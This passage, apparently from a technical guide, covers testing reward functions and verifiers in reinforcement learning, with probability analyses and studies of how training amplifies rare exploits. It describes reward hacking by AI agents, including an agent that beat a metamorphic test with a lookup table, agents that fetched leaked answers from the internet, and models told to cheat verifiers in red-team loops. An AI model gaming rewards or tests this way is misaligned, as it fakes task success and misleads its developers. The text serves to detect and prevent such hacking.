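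Testing a reward function mainly takes human time. Each test for the room is only a few lines long, but someone has to decide whether its rule is true and investigate every failure. If the even split of errors that Claessen and Hughes reported holds for rewards, about two in three failures will be fixed by correcting the test rather than the reward function. For a reward with a handful of terms, the whole job probably takes hours rather than weeks.

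### Properties written by language models

Language models can now do part of this work. An early study, *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), introduced a way to score the tests they write. It had a language model create property mutants, which are versions of a function whose output violates one particular property. Ordinary mutants, made by changing the source code, may not violate the property being tested. A test covers the property if it kills at least one of its property mutants. For the reward in the room, a property mutant for "the effort part is never positive" might return the effort penalty with its sign reversed.

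The early results were poor. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with the best model and prompt, only 41 percent of the generated tests ran without error and passed on the existing code, and the tests captured at most 21 percent of the documented properties.

For *PBT-Bench*, Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, including sign errors and references to the wrong variable, that generic random inputs almost never trigger. Language models had to work out the rules from the documentation and write Hypothesis tests. When told to use property-based testing, the models found between 42 and 83 percent of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81 percent, but when the prompt asked only for a failing test, it stopped after exposing a single bug. A tester should therefore ask a model to cover the whole specification.

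Different models missed different bugs. Together, eight models under both prompts reliably found 99.5 percent of the bugs, 12.7 percentage points more than the best single model and prompt. Running several models on the same reward function is therefore likely to help. But every bug in the benchmark violates a documented rule, and many reward functions have little documentation beyond the code.

Maaz and colleagues tested a language-model agent on real software. The agent read 933 modules from 100 Python packages, proposed properties, ran the tests and wrote 984 bug reports. Each module took about 9 minutes and cost $5.87. In a sample of 50 reports, 56 percent described valid bugs. A range check caught one in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a random generator sometimes returned negative values for a distribution that has none.

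From these figures, Maaz and colleagues estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug. The true cost may be higher because the sample excluded the fifth of reports that a model had scored lowest. If none of those reports were valid, the cost would be about $12.40 per valid bug. Both figures are small compared with the cost of most training runs, but they exclude the time needed to review the reports, and the two reviewers often disagreed at first about which ones were valid.

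Some false reports arose because the agent mistook an intentional design choice for a bug. For example, it reported a Python class for not behaving like a dictionary, although the maintainer had never meant it to. With reward functions, mistaking a bug for a design choice is more dangerous. Maaz and colleagues tell their agent to test only properties supported by the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it. This reduces false alarms, but a model given max(0, d(s) − d(s′)) in the clipped-progress program may infer that progress should never be negative, and then write a property that the faulty program always satisfies and the correct one violates.

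Giving the model the task description but not the reward code prevents it from copying such errors. It can still miss a requirement that the description leaves out. For example, "get there, and don't waste energy" doesn't mention arriving quickly.

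## Why random tests miss states that an optimizer reaches

The stray-bonus program gives 100 points for every step that ends in a forgotten box. The range check would catch any such step, but random steps end in the box so rarely that even 10,000 random cases of each of the six tests would usually miss the bonus. A trained agent, however, may end nearly every step there.

### The chance of finding a bug

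If a share p of random test cases expose a bug, n independent cases all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

For the range check and the stray bonus, p is one in a million, so 100 cases almost always miss the bug. The probability that n cases all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) for small p. To find the bug with 95 percent confidence, a tester has to lower this probability to 0.05, which happens when pn is about 3. That takes about 3/p cases, or 3 million.

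If n random cases all pass, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 100 passing cases, the program could still be wrong on 3 percent of steps.

Three million range checks take only about 30 seconds if each takes 10 microseconds, so a patient tester would find the forgotten box. The box restricts just two coordinates, each to a thousandth of its range. A bug that restricts more variables this tightly soon becomes too rare for random testing:

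| Variables restricted | Share of cases | Cases for 95% confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 seconds |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8 hours |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 11 months |

### A bound on the wrong distribution

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often the generator's cases hit a bug. During training, the steps come from the policy instead, which may strongly favor steps that the generator rarely produces.

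Let K be the largest factor by which the policy makes any step more likely than the generator does. If the generator hits the bug on a share p of its steps, the policy hits it on at most a share Kp. After n clean test cases, the bound for the policy is therefore

share of the policy's steps that hit the bug < 3K/n

Suppose 3 million random steps pass the test. If K is 100, the policy hits the bug on fewer than one step in 10,000. But an agent that stands still in the forgotten box spends all its steps in a millionth of the floor, so K is at least a million. The bound is then at least 100 percent, so it doesn't limit how often the agent hits the bug.

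Reward functions learned from human preferences have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a learned reward can be accurate on average over the observed data and still fail, because optimization can concentrate on outputs whose reward is far too high.

### Reward-weighted sampling

A simple model shows how far an optimizer can shift probability toward a rare bug. When developers train a language model, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. Training then maximizes

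average reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over outputs x drawn from the new policy π.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. This requires r(x) − β ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) to be the same for every output, where r(x) is the reward. Solving for π gives

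π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

The best policy therefore samples each output in proportion to its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *GARDO* (2025), which applies this result to diffusion models, a type of model that generates images, writes it as a ratio between two outputs:

π(x₁)/π(x₂) = π₀(x₁)/π₀(x₂) · exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β)

Now suppose that a buggy region has starting probability p and earns Δ more than everything else. The odds of landing in it are p/(1 − p) · exp(Δ/β), so it holds half the probability when

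Δ = β · ln((1 − p)/p) ≈ β · ln(1/p)

For a one-in-a-million region, ln(1/p) is about 13.8. The table shows how quickly such a region takes over:

| Reward advantage | Probability of the region |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 4.6β | 1 in 10,000 |
| 9.2β | 1 in 100 |
| 13.8β | 1 in 2 |
| 18.4β | 99 in 100 |

In the room, the advantage grows with every step in the box. If the starting policy chooses actions uniformly at random, one action in 10,000 keeps the agent in the box. Each extra step there makes the trajectory 10,000 times less likely under the starting policy but adds 100 to its return. The resulting factor of exp(100/β) outweighs the lost probability if β is below 100/ln(10,000), or about 10.9. With β = 5, each extra step multiplies the trajectory's weight by about 49,000, so the best policy stays in the box for as long as it can.

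With a verifier that returns only 0 or 1, an exploit can't score higher than a correct answer, so the ratio between their probabilities stays at its starting value. If a model initially solves a problem in 10 percent of attempts and finds an exploit once in a million, the exploit remains 100,000 times rarer than the correct answer. But on a problem that the model never solves, every other output scores 0, and the same exploit's probability reaches one half when β is about 0.07. This fits Helff and colleagues' finding that models took most of their shortcuts on the harder train tasks.

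### The cost of a rare event

If the policy moves entirely into a region with starting probability p and keeps the relative probabilities inside it, the divergence is exactly ln(1/p). Making the region 1,000 times less likely multiplies the number of random tests needed to reach it by 1,000 but adds only 6.9 to the divergence. A penalty on divergence therefore protects only weakly against rare bugs with large rewards.

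The training objective penalizes divergence from the starting policy, not the amount of computing, so the penalty can be small even when the search is very large. Best-of-n sampling, for example, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs about 693,000 draws for an even chance of including a one-in-a-million exploit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound of ln(n) on the method's divergence from the starting policy, which is about 13.4 for that many draws.

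A policy that uses a rare exploit only some of the time pays even less. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, approximate the divergence of a policy that produces a particular output in a share α of its attempts and otherwise behaves as before. If the output's starting probability is q, and α is small but much larger than q, the divergence is about

α · ln(α/q)

Using a one-in-a-million exploit in 1 percent of attempts therefore costs only about 0.09.

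Their main result concerns what happens when the reward's errors have no upper limit. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential function. In the proof, the policy raises the total probability of errors larger than t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds about c or more to the average reward, whatever the size of t. The table works out the cost for c = 10 with two invented error distributions:

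| Errors larger than | Raised to | Cost if their starting probability is t⁻³ (heavy tail) | Cost if it is e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.16 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

When the reward errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can gain the same average reward with almost no penalty for moving away from the starting policy by using rarer and larger errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and doing the real task no better than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty instead raises true quality without limit.

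Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. A policy that wrote the best string in 1 percent of attempts would have raised the average reward by about 0.02. Its KL divergence from the starting policy would have been about 13, because the starting policy was so unlikely to write that string. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that reward errors are independent of quality in practice.

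Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this extreme failure. The milder failure in the room can still happen because, although the reward for each step is bounded, the advantage of staying in the box is far above 13.8β for any ordinary β.

The chi-squared divergence penalizes rare exploits much more heavily than the KL divergence does. It averages (π(x)/π₀(x))² over the starting policy and subtracts 1, so it rises sharply when an output becomes much more likely. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) notes that it is never smaller than the KL divergence. If the starting policy uses an exploit once in a million attempts, using it in 1 percent of attempts gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100, compared with a KL divergence of 0.09. Using it every time gives about a million, compared with 13.8. With the chi-squared penalty, the exploit needs a reward advantage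 of about a million β, rather than 13.8β, for the optimized policy to use it half the time.

The chi-squared penalty also holds back rare successes. If the starting policy solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, the penalty will suppress that solution as strongly as it would an exploit. Zhang and colleagues proved that a related family of penalties limits how far the reward can rise if the reward's tail isn't too heavy. In their experiments, the stronger penalties kept the training reward better aligned with a separate, stronger reward model. The researchers had to make the training reward's tail heavier artificially, since common reward models appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

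### Many more samples

Reward-weighted sampling describes the policy that training would produce if it found the true optimum, but not how training gets there. This matters because an optimizer can't learn to exploit a bug it never encounters.

Sometimes the optimizer encounters a bug only because it takes many more samples than the tester. A training run of 100 million steps would enter the forgotten box about 100 times even if the agent wandered uniformly over the floor. A test with 100 random steps would have to run a million times to enter it as often. This difference hardly matters for bugs as broad as those Ray planted, where a search usually found an exploit within two queries. For a narrow bug, it can determine whether the tester or the optimizer finds it first.

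### A slope of rising reward

An optimizer needs far fewer samples if the reward rises on the way to the bug. Suppose a different faulty program gives 100 points in the box and 10 points less for each unit of distance from it. A simple search can compare a step in each of four directions, take the best one, and halve its step length whenever no step raises the reward. Starting from the other side of the room, it needs on the order of 100 reward evaluations to reach the box, while random sampling needs about a million.

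But this slope also makes the bug easy to test for, because the extra reward is now wrong over most of the room and the quarter-turn test fails almost immediately. A narrow bug is harder to find when the slope leading to it comes from a correct part of the reward.

For example, if the box is one unit from the goal, the progress term leads agents toward the box as they learn the task. From a position where the whole box is within reach, a uniformly random action lands inside it with probability 1 in 10,000, 100 times the rate for random steps across the room. The reward is correct everywhere outside the box, so a test can detect the error only by landing inside it.

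A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 can also guide a policy step by step, because small changes to the policy can raise its chance of acceptance. The agent trained on *Gaia2* may have learned this way, if each addition to its code made the language-model judge a little more likely to accept a wrong answer.

### One accidental hit

After an optimizer has hit a bug by accident, it can make the next hit more likely. Suppose an exploit occurs once in a million attempts, and each hit doubles the chance of another. On average, the first hit takes a million attempts, the second takes 500,000 more, and the third 250,000 more:

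1,000,000 + 500,000 + 250,000 + … < 2,000,000

After 19 hits, the policy uses the exploit in more than half of its attempts. About half of the attempts needed to reach that point come before the first hit, and the last 10 hits take only about 4,000 attempts altogether. A developer who checks the policy's behavior halfway through such a run would probably find no sign of the exploit.

Many training algorithms also estimate how much future reward each state leads to. These estimates can rise toward the box even where the reward function is flat. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in the box is worth about 100/(1 − 0.99), or 10,000. A position 20 steps away is worth about 10,000 × 0.99²⁰, or 8,200, which is far more than walking to the goal can return. Once these estimates spread outward from the box, the agent has a reason to go there from anywhere in the room.

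The analysis by Moya and colleagues suggests that a rare exploit doesn't always get this start. Their model averages training over all possible responses, so chance doesn't affect which ones are reinforced. While accepted errors are rare, they barely reinforce themselves, and their share grows only if learning to give correct responses also makes the errors more likely, perhaps because both use similar wording.

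*Collision detection failure in Ant-UMaze*, a bug report by the GitHub user abagaria, describes the ant passing through walls in AntMaze, the maze task mentioned earlier. This happened rarely at first, but the agent reproduced it more reliably as training went on. The training algorithm gave the ant a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and passing through a wall presumably led to some.

This was a bug in the simulator's collision detection, not in the reward function. Even a perfect test of the reward program would have missed it, because the program can correctly calculate the reward for a position that the ant should never have reached. A tester could instead check that the path between consecutive positions never crosses a wall, but with random actions that test might also need a very long run to catch the bug. The report illustrates the mechanism but gives no figures for how often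 the ant passed through walls.

### Bonuses that stay unfound

An agent may go through an entire training run without finding an isolated bonus if no slope in the reward leads to it. Suppose an agent always starts at (8, 0), the forgotten box is on the far side of the room, and the agent moves uniformly at random for 100,000 steps before it learns to walk straight to the goal. It has about a 10 percent chance of entering the box during those steps. If it doesn't, it may never go near the box again. About nine in ten such runs would look clean despite using the same faulty program as the rest.

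*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) proves a more general version of this. If a reward is wrong only on outputs the starting policy is very unlikely to produce, then for a given length of training, the resulting policy stays close to the one the correct reward would have produced. This holds even if every update takes all possible outputs into account, because each output's effect on the update is proportional to its probability.

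In the simplest version of the model, changing the score of one output has no direct effect on the others. An output with starting probability p then needs training time of order 1/p to become likely, so training finds an isolated bug no faster than random testing does. The theorem's guarantee weakens in longer runs because the largest starting probability it covers shrinks exponentially with training time.

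Learning the real task can delay an exploit further. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with one rare output worth 1, a more common output worth 0.8, and other outputs worth −1. The policy first settled on the output worth 0.8 and stayed there for a long time. The underlying theorem shows that the best output can become even rarer during that time. In the stray-bonus program, walking to the goal as intended corresponds to the second-best output. An agent that learns to do this early may stop exploring before it finds the box.

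These results come from a model with a single prompt and exact updates, whereas real policies can transfer what they learn from one output to another. Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to errors on improbable answers when judging real reward models, but this didn't consistently improve predictions of which reward model would train a better language model.

A clean training run is therefore weak evidence that the reward function is correct. Two OLMo models took no shortcuts in the train tasks despite training with verifier rewards, but a model trained for longer or from a different starting policy could still exploit the verifier.

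### Estimates of the remaining risk

Fuzzing researchers have tried to estimate the chance that more testing would find something new. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme treats each path or other piece of a program's code as a species that a test can discover. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) compares a tester to an ecologist who samples arthropods in a rain forest. If many species have turned up only once, the next sample is quite likely to contain a new one.

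The Good–Turing estimator makes this idea precise:

estimated rate of new discoveries = species seen exactly once / number of samples

If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 20 branches of the program have each been reached by only one of them, the estimated chance that the next input reaches a new branch is 20 in a million. When no bug has appeared, testers use this estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, since most newly reached branches contain no bug.

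The estimate can be much too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which the hundredth run takes a rarely used path through about 1,000 pieces of code. The number of pieces seen exactly once rises from 4 to 1,021, which raises the estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen exactly once. Three of the 100 runs do, so the new estimate is 0.03.

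On eight real programs, their method's median error was one-fifth of the Good–Turing estimator's. In four programs, it still overstated the chance of finding an actual bug by factors of about 40 to 350 on average. Overestimates can waste testing time, but they don't give a tester false confidence.

When a reward function is short, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next step reaches an unseen branch can be too low. After 100,000 random steps in the stray-bonus program, a tester has almost certainly seen every ordinary branch many times and probably never entered the box. In that case, no branch has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero. The rule of three at least gives a nonzero upper bound of 3 in 100,000.

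These methods also assume that every input comes from the same distribution. A feedback-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption, because building on earlier inputs raises the chance of reaching particular bugs over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this effect adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for fuzzing without feedback substantially underestimate the risk. A tester who relied on one might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

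Lee and Böhme measured such errors on the same eight programs. One existing estimator for feedback-guided fuzzing gave estimates that were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and by about 2,600 on average. Their own estimator's results were too high by a factor of about 33 on average. The bias may fade late in a fuzzing run, when feedback no longer helps much. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out an experiment to check this.

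There is less reason to expect the bias to fade in reinforcement learning. A fuzzer's feedback favors inputs that reach new code, which eventually runs out, whereas training favors behavior that earns more reward. The forgotten box gives 100 points on every visit. A tester can restore the fixed distribution by freezing the policy and sampling only from that version, but the estimate may no longer hold after the next training update.

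## Drawing test cases from policies and attackers

A check that takes microseconds can run on every step of a training run as well as on random steps. In the stray-bonus program, the range check would then fail the first time an agent entered the forgotten box, before training had made such visits common. The property is the same, but the test cases now come from the policy instead of a generator that samples from the whole room.

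By the time testers find a bug this way, the training that came before it may be wasted. They can get similar cases earlier by steering a generator toward high rewards, by sampling from the policy before training or after a short trial run, or by asking a capable language model to cheat the reward function.

### Steering the generator

*Targeted property-based testing* (Löscher and Sagonas, 2017) replaces purely random generation with a search. Each test produces a score for how close the case came to breaking the property, and the tool uses that score to choose the next case.

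Löscher and Sagonas (2018), in *Automating Targeted Property-Based Testing*, test the property that every node in a 42-node network is fewer than 21 links away from one central node. A long chain of nodes violates this property, but random networks almost never contain one, and all 100,000 random cases passed. When the search favored networks with longer distances, it found a counterexample after 1,548 cases on average.

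Their search makes small changes to a case and tends to keep those that raise the score. Someone has to define a small change that leaves the case valid, which took 31 lines of code for the networks, compared with 5 for the random generator. Löscher and Sagonas therefore derived the changes automatically from the generator. In a test of a radio protocol, finding a failure took an average of 7 hours 46 minutes with random cases, 2 hours 19 minutes with the derived changes, and 2 hours 12 minutes with hand-written ones.

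Hypothesis offers this kind of search through a function called `target`. Here it steers the out-and-back test in the room toward loops that earn more:

```python
from hypothesis import assume, given, settings, target

@settings(max_examples=10_000)
@given(position, action)
def test_loop_gain(s, a):
    s2 = move(s, a)
    assume(distance(s) > 0.5 and distance(s2) > 0.5)
    back = (s[0] - s2[0], s[1] - s2[1])
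    gain = reward(s, a, s2)[0] + reward(s2, back, s)[0]
    target(gain)                   # prefer cases with a higher gain
    assert gain <= 1e-9
```

Random cases are enough to expose the clipped-progress and effort-sign bugs in this test. Steering also measures how much an optimizer could gain from each bug, because it pushes the gain per round trip toward 13.74 in the first program and 0.4 in the second. The tester can get this measure by removing the assertion and reading the best score in the test statistics. With the assertion in place, the tool stops searching after a failure and may shrink the case until it barely fails. According to Hypothesis' *API Reference*, steering has a noticeable effect above 1,000 cases and an obvious one by about 10,000.

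Steering can also find failures that random cases rarely hit. The effort-sign program exceeds the bound on the total reward in only one random step in 70,000, but the reward rises smoothly toward those steps, so the search can follow the increase to reach them. The test should call `target` only for steps that end outside the goal, or the search will settle on steps that earn the legitimate bonus of 100.

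The stray bonus has no such slope, so steering doesn't help find it. A full numerical optimizer, the next step beyond steering, would have the same difficulty. Hypothesis also warns that a poorly chosen score can lead the search away from bugs.

### Sixteen answers per task

An untrained robot policy acts almost randomly, so sampling from it adds little to testing with random actions. A language model can already write plausible answers before reinforcement learning begins. Its wrong answers are useful test cases because training will start by rewarding any that the verifier accepts.

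Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how well such samples predict what training will reward. The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks with about three tests each. A related project, MBPP+, supplies about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks, rewarding it for passing the original tests in one arm and the extra tests in the other. Each arm used five random seeds, and the arms were otherwise identical.

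Before training, Zhang drew 16 answers per task from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. A task's leakiness score is

leakiness = answers that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones / answers that pass the original tests

This score predicted where the original tests would reward false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 216 tasks (1 would mean exactly the same order). On tasks with leakiness above zero, 45.9 percent of the rewarded answers were false positives, compared with 2.1 percent on the other tasks. Two other small models gave correlations of 0.81 and 0.70.

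The arm trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the other arm. On held-out tasks scored with the extra tests, it did 0.20 points worse, and a true loss above 0.75 points is unlikely. The weaker tests therefore inflated the reward without measurably harming what the model learned.

Disagreement between the two sets of tests overstates the number of wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the first model and confirmed that 48 percent were wrong. For the rest, the disagreement had other causes, such as extra tests that rejected correct code or used invalid inputs.

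### Errors that did not grow

In Zhang's experiment, false positives made up 14.5 percent of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, with no clear trend over 400 steps. The share also showed no growth in 800-step runs with the two other models, which had 1.3 billion and 1 billion parameters, but one of those two tests would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63 percent of the time.

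The untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang looked for 11 recurring errors in the untrained models' answers that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of the 11, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these answers as after training. Training seems to have kept rewarding errors the models already made, without teaching them to seek those errors out.

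This is evidence that training doesn't always amplify a verifier's mistakes. A pass-or-fail reward favors wrong answers only when every accepted answer in a group is wrong. This happened in 12 to 14 percent of the groups with at least one accepted answer, yet the share of false positives didn't grow.

The result is less reassuring about rare exploits, because sixteen answers are too few to reveal one that a model uses once in a million attempts. Even common errors can go undetected. If only four answers pass the original tests and all four are correct, the score is zero, but the true leakiness could still be as high as 60 percent. Answers produced during training revealed false positives on 74 tasks that the audit had rated clean, although the estimated overall rate stayed at about 15 percent.

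Egashira and colleagues found that training can collapse even when the false-positive rate starts very low. Their result may differ from Zhang's because their exploit worked on more problems. Their trigger word earned a reward on every problem, so learning to use it on one helped on all the others, whereas a wrong MBPP program usually earns a reward on only one task.

An exploit that works on every task is easier to find by pooling samples across tasks. A trigger word that appears in one answer in 1,000 will probably be missing from the 16 answers to any one task, but it should appear about four times in 4,000 answers, 16 for each of 250 tasks. The tester then needs a stricter verifier to show that the answers containing the word are wrong.

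### Trial runs and saved trajectories

Samples from the untrained policy also can't show when exploits will take over. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts exploit the reward. Runs from the same starting policy had markedly different results when the curriculum, the learning rate or the number of sampled attempts changed. A short trial run should therefore use the same settings as the planned run.

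Research on control tasks had already shown how much the learning algorithm matters. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) used a small grid where an agent has to drink before it can eat. The true score counts the steps on which the agent isn't hungry. With one hand-written reward function, agents averaged a total true score of 232,055 during training with the DDQN algorithm, but only 107 with A2C. The discount factor also mattered, since rankings of 5,196 reward functions by true score had a correlation of only 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8.

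Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to design a reward for this task. For 53 percent of the submitted rewards, the best policy failed to do the task properly in at least one layout of the grid. Under one such reward, the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Many rewards worked when the food and water were close together but not when they were far apart. Among 22 participants whose designs were valid in at least the easiest layout, 68 percent had tried another reward that did much better than their submission with at least one standard algorithm.

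A trial run that reveals no problems with one algorithm and one layout is therefore weak evidence about other algorithms or layouts. Poor results with a second algorithm don't prove that the reward has a bug, since the agent may have failed to learn. But different algorithms produce different behavior, so using several tests the properties on a wider range of cases.

In the clipped-progress program, a trial run will expose the bug once the agent learns to pace back and forth, because the agent's return will soon pass 241, roughly the most that any trajectory can earn under the intended formula. Trial runs are much less useful for finding the stray bonus. If each run includes 100,000 random steps and has a 10 percent chance of entering the box, it takes 29 runs to be 95 percent confident that at least one will enter it. Those runs include 2.9 million random steps, about as many as testing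 random steps directly would take.

Saving the highest-scoring trajectories keeps a record of bugs that runs find only by chance. If one run in ten finds the box, a tester can replay that run's steps through every later version of the reward program and mutate them to look for similar bugs.

### A model asked to cheat

For language-model tasks, a tester can ask a capable model to earn the reward without doing the task. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave three models this instruction on 1,968 command-line agent tasks. The models had access to the task but not the verifier's code, and found exploits in 323 tasks, or 16 percent. Many of these tasks had several independent exploits, so fixing one left others open.

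In the November 2026 version of *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Shreshth Rajan attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests and reference fixes. An attacking model proposed code changes, called patches, that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran each passing patch and the reference fix on the same inputs to see whether they behaved differently:

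| Attacker | Tasks that accept a different patch | Tasks where the difference affects a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference fix hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The percentages depend on the attacker as well as the tests, so an audit with a weak attacker can make a verifier look safer than it is. In the first two rows, the attacker saw part of the reference fix and was told not to copy it. A policy in training wouldn't see that fix, so the third row is closer to its situation. The last column is a stricter count, since a patch that behaves differently from the reference on some other input may still be valid.

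Comparing patches with the reference fix also removes false alarms. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see that fix, 31 percent of its passing "exploits" were the same fix, perhaps because the easiest way to pass the tests for a small bug is to solve the problem.

Wrong patches also earned rewards in real training data. Rajan examined 873 patches from a set used to train a coding agent, all of which passed their tests but differed from the reference fix. When run, 19.4 percent gave a different result on a case described in the issue, and a reviewing model judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong. Both of the first two model reviews called the same 6.4 percent wrong, and at least one of them called 10.5 percent wrong. In a second training set, 5.4 percent were judged wrong. No person labeled these patches.

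### Repairs that reject correct answers

An exploit shows where a verifier needs repair, but the repair can introduce a new bug. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the exploits and ran 105 of them on the correct reference fixes. The fixes failed 61.9 percent of these tests, for reasons such as a wrong import or an assertion that contradicted the documentation.

Asking another model whether a test blocks an exploit is also unreliable. Of the 61 "yes" answers that Rajan could settle by running the code, 31 were right. The tester should therefore run each repair test on both the reference solution, where it should pass, and the exploit, where it should fail.

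One reference solution may not be enough to check that a repaired verifier still accepts legitimate solutions. Zhong and colleagues alternated between an attacker, a model that repairs the verifier, and a solver that attempts the task honestly. In one set of tasks, they saved time by replacing the solver with just the reference solution, and the repairs silently blocked a legitimate way of loading code that the reference didn't use.

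Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, developed this loop further. They first moved the verifier into a separate environment that the agent couldn't change. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then searched for exploits and repaired them, with the advantage of seeing the verifier's code. Each repair had to pass a review, accept known correct solutions and leave the task solvable by a model starting afresh. The table shows how a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, did on 102 tasks:

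| Verifier | Honest attempts accepted | Attacks accepted, code hidden | Attacks accepted, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair after collecting up to 15 exploits, with checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair after collecting up to 15 exploits, without checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Repeated attack and repair, with checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

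Repeated repair stopped more attacks than a single repair because each new version of the verifier was attacked in turn. A single repair without the checks was stricter but also rejected more honest attempts. Even the best verifier accepted most attacks by a model that could read its code, so a weaker attacker's failure to find more exploits doesn't show that none remain.

Attackers can also overlook simple flaws. Rajan damaged the correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks in known ways, such as rescaling them or replacing values with NaN. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, and the one-shot attacks had exploited none of the five. An attacking model looks for a shortcut to the reward, whereas these altered outputs systematically test the grader's tolerances and fields it may never read.

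### What Avalon-M1's audits missed

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained teams of language-model agents in 147 environments. They audited the environments before training and made another 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories after it began. Not all of these fixes concerned exploits, as some repaired crashes or tasks that nobody could pass. But many kinds of problem first appeared in the agents' behavior rather than in code review.

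The most widespread exploitable flaw, found in 60 environments, was revealing part of the reference answer or the hidden tests, for example in feedback or error messages. A tester could check for this before training by submitting wrong answers and searching every reply for the reference answer.

Trivial answers also earned substantial rewards in 16 environments. In one, a program that reported an error for every input scored 75 percent as much as the best honest program, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. The do-nothing test would have caught this if it had included constant answers. It should also include random answers, because in another environment a constant answer earned nothing, but the researchers calculated that random guessing would have scored eight times as much as a partial reference implementation.

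Fixing one flaw often led agents to exploit another. After the researchers removed later changes from the version history of some software projects, agents in 24 of 66 sessions got the code from the internet instead. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

One agent, asked to write a compiler, got around a metamorphic test. To catch memorized outputs, the environment graded each submission on altered copies of public test programs, but the alterations changed only names and spacing. The agent built a lookup table of outputs that ignored both. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. Other alterations, such as redundant parentheses, made the table fail on 98.6 percent of programs. Zarov and colleagues consider the complete fix to be generating new programs for every build.

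They repeated their audits every one to three days during training. In each round, they checked rules that should hold in every session, such as finite rewards and no more than one final result. They also looked for large groups of sessions with the same score, and reconstructed what the agents had submitted in the three best sessions of each environment. They confirmed each finding in the original logs before acting on it. Some of their safeguards had blocked honest work, so an automatic alarm should not decide the reward by itself.

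### A testing procedure

The evidence supports running the cheapest tests first and continuing to test after training starts:

| Stage | Test cases | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Random, extreme and steered inputs | Properties of single steps, symmetries, monotonicity and loops |
| Before training | Trivial policies and known successes | Trivial behavior earns no reward for success; successes earn it |
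| Before training | At least 16 answers per task from the starting model | Comparison with a stricter verifier |
| Before training | Attacks by the strongest available model | Comparison with a reference solution by running both |
| Trial run | Trajectories from the planned settings, then other algorithms and layouts | The same properties, plus an upper bound on the return |
| During training | Every step, where checks are cheap | Range, finite values and other fast properties |
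| During training | Random accepted answers, top scores and clusters of equal scores | A stricter verifier and inspection of what the agent did |

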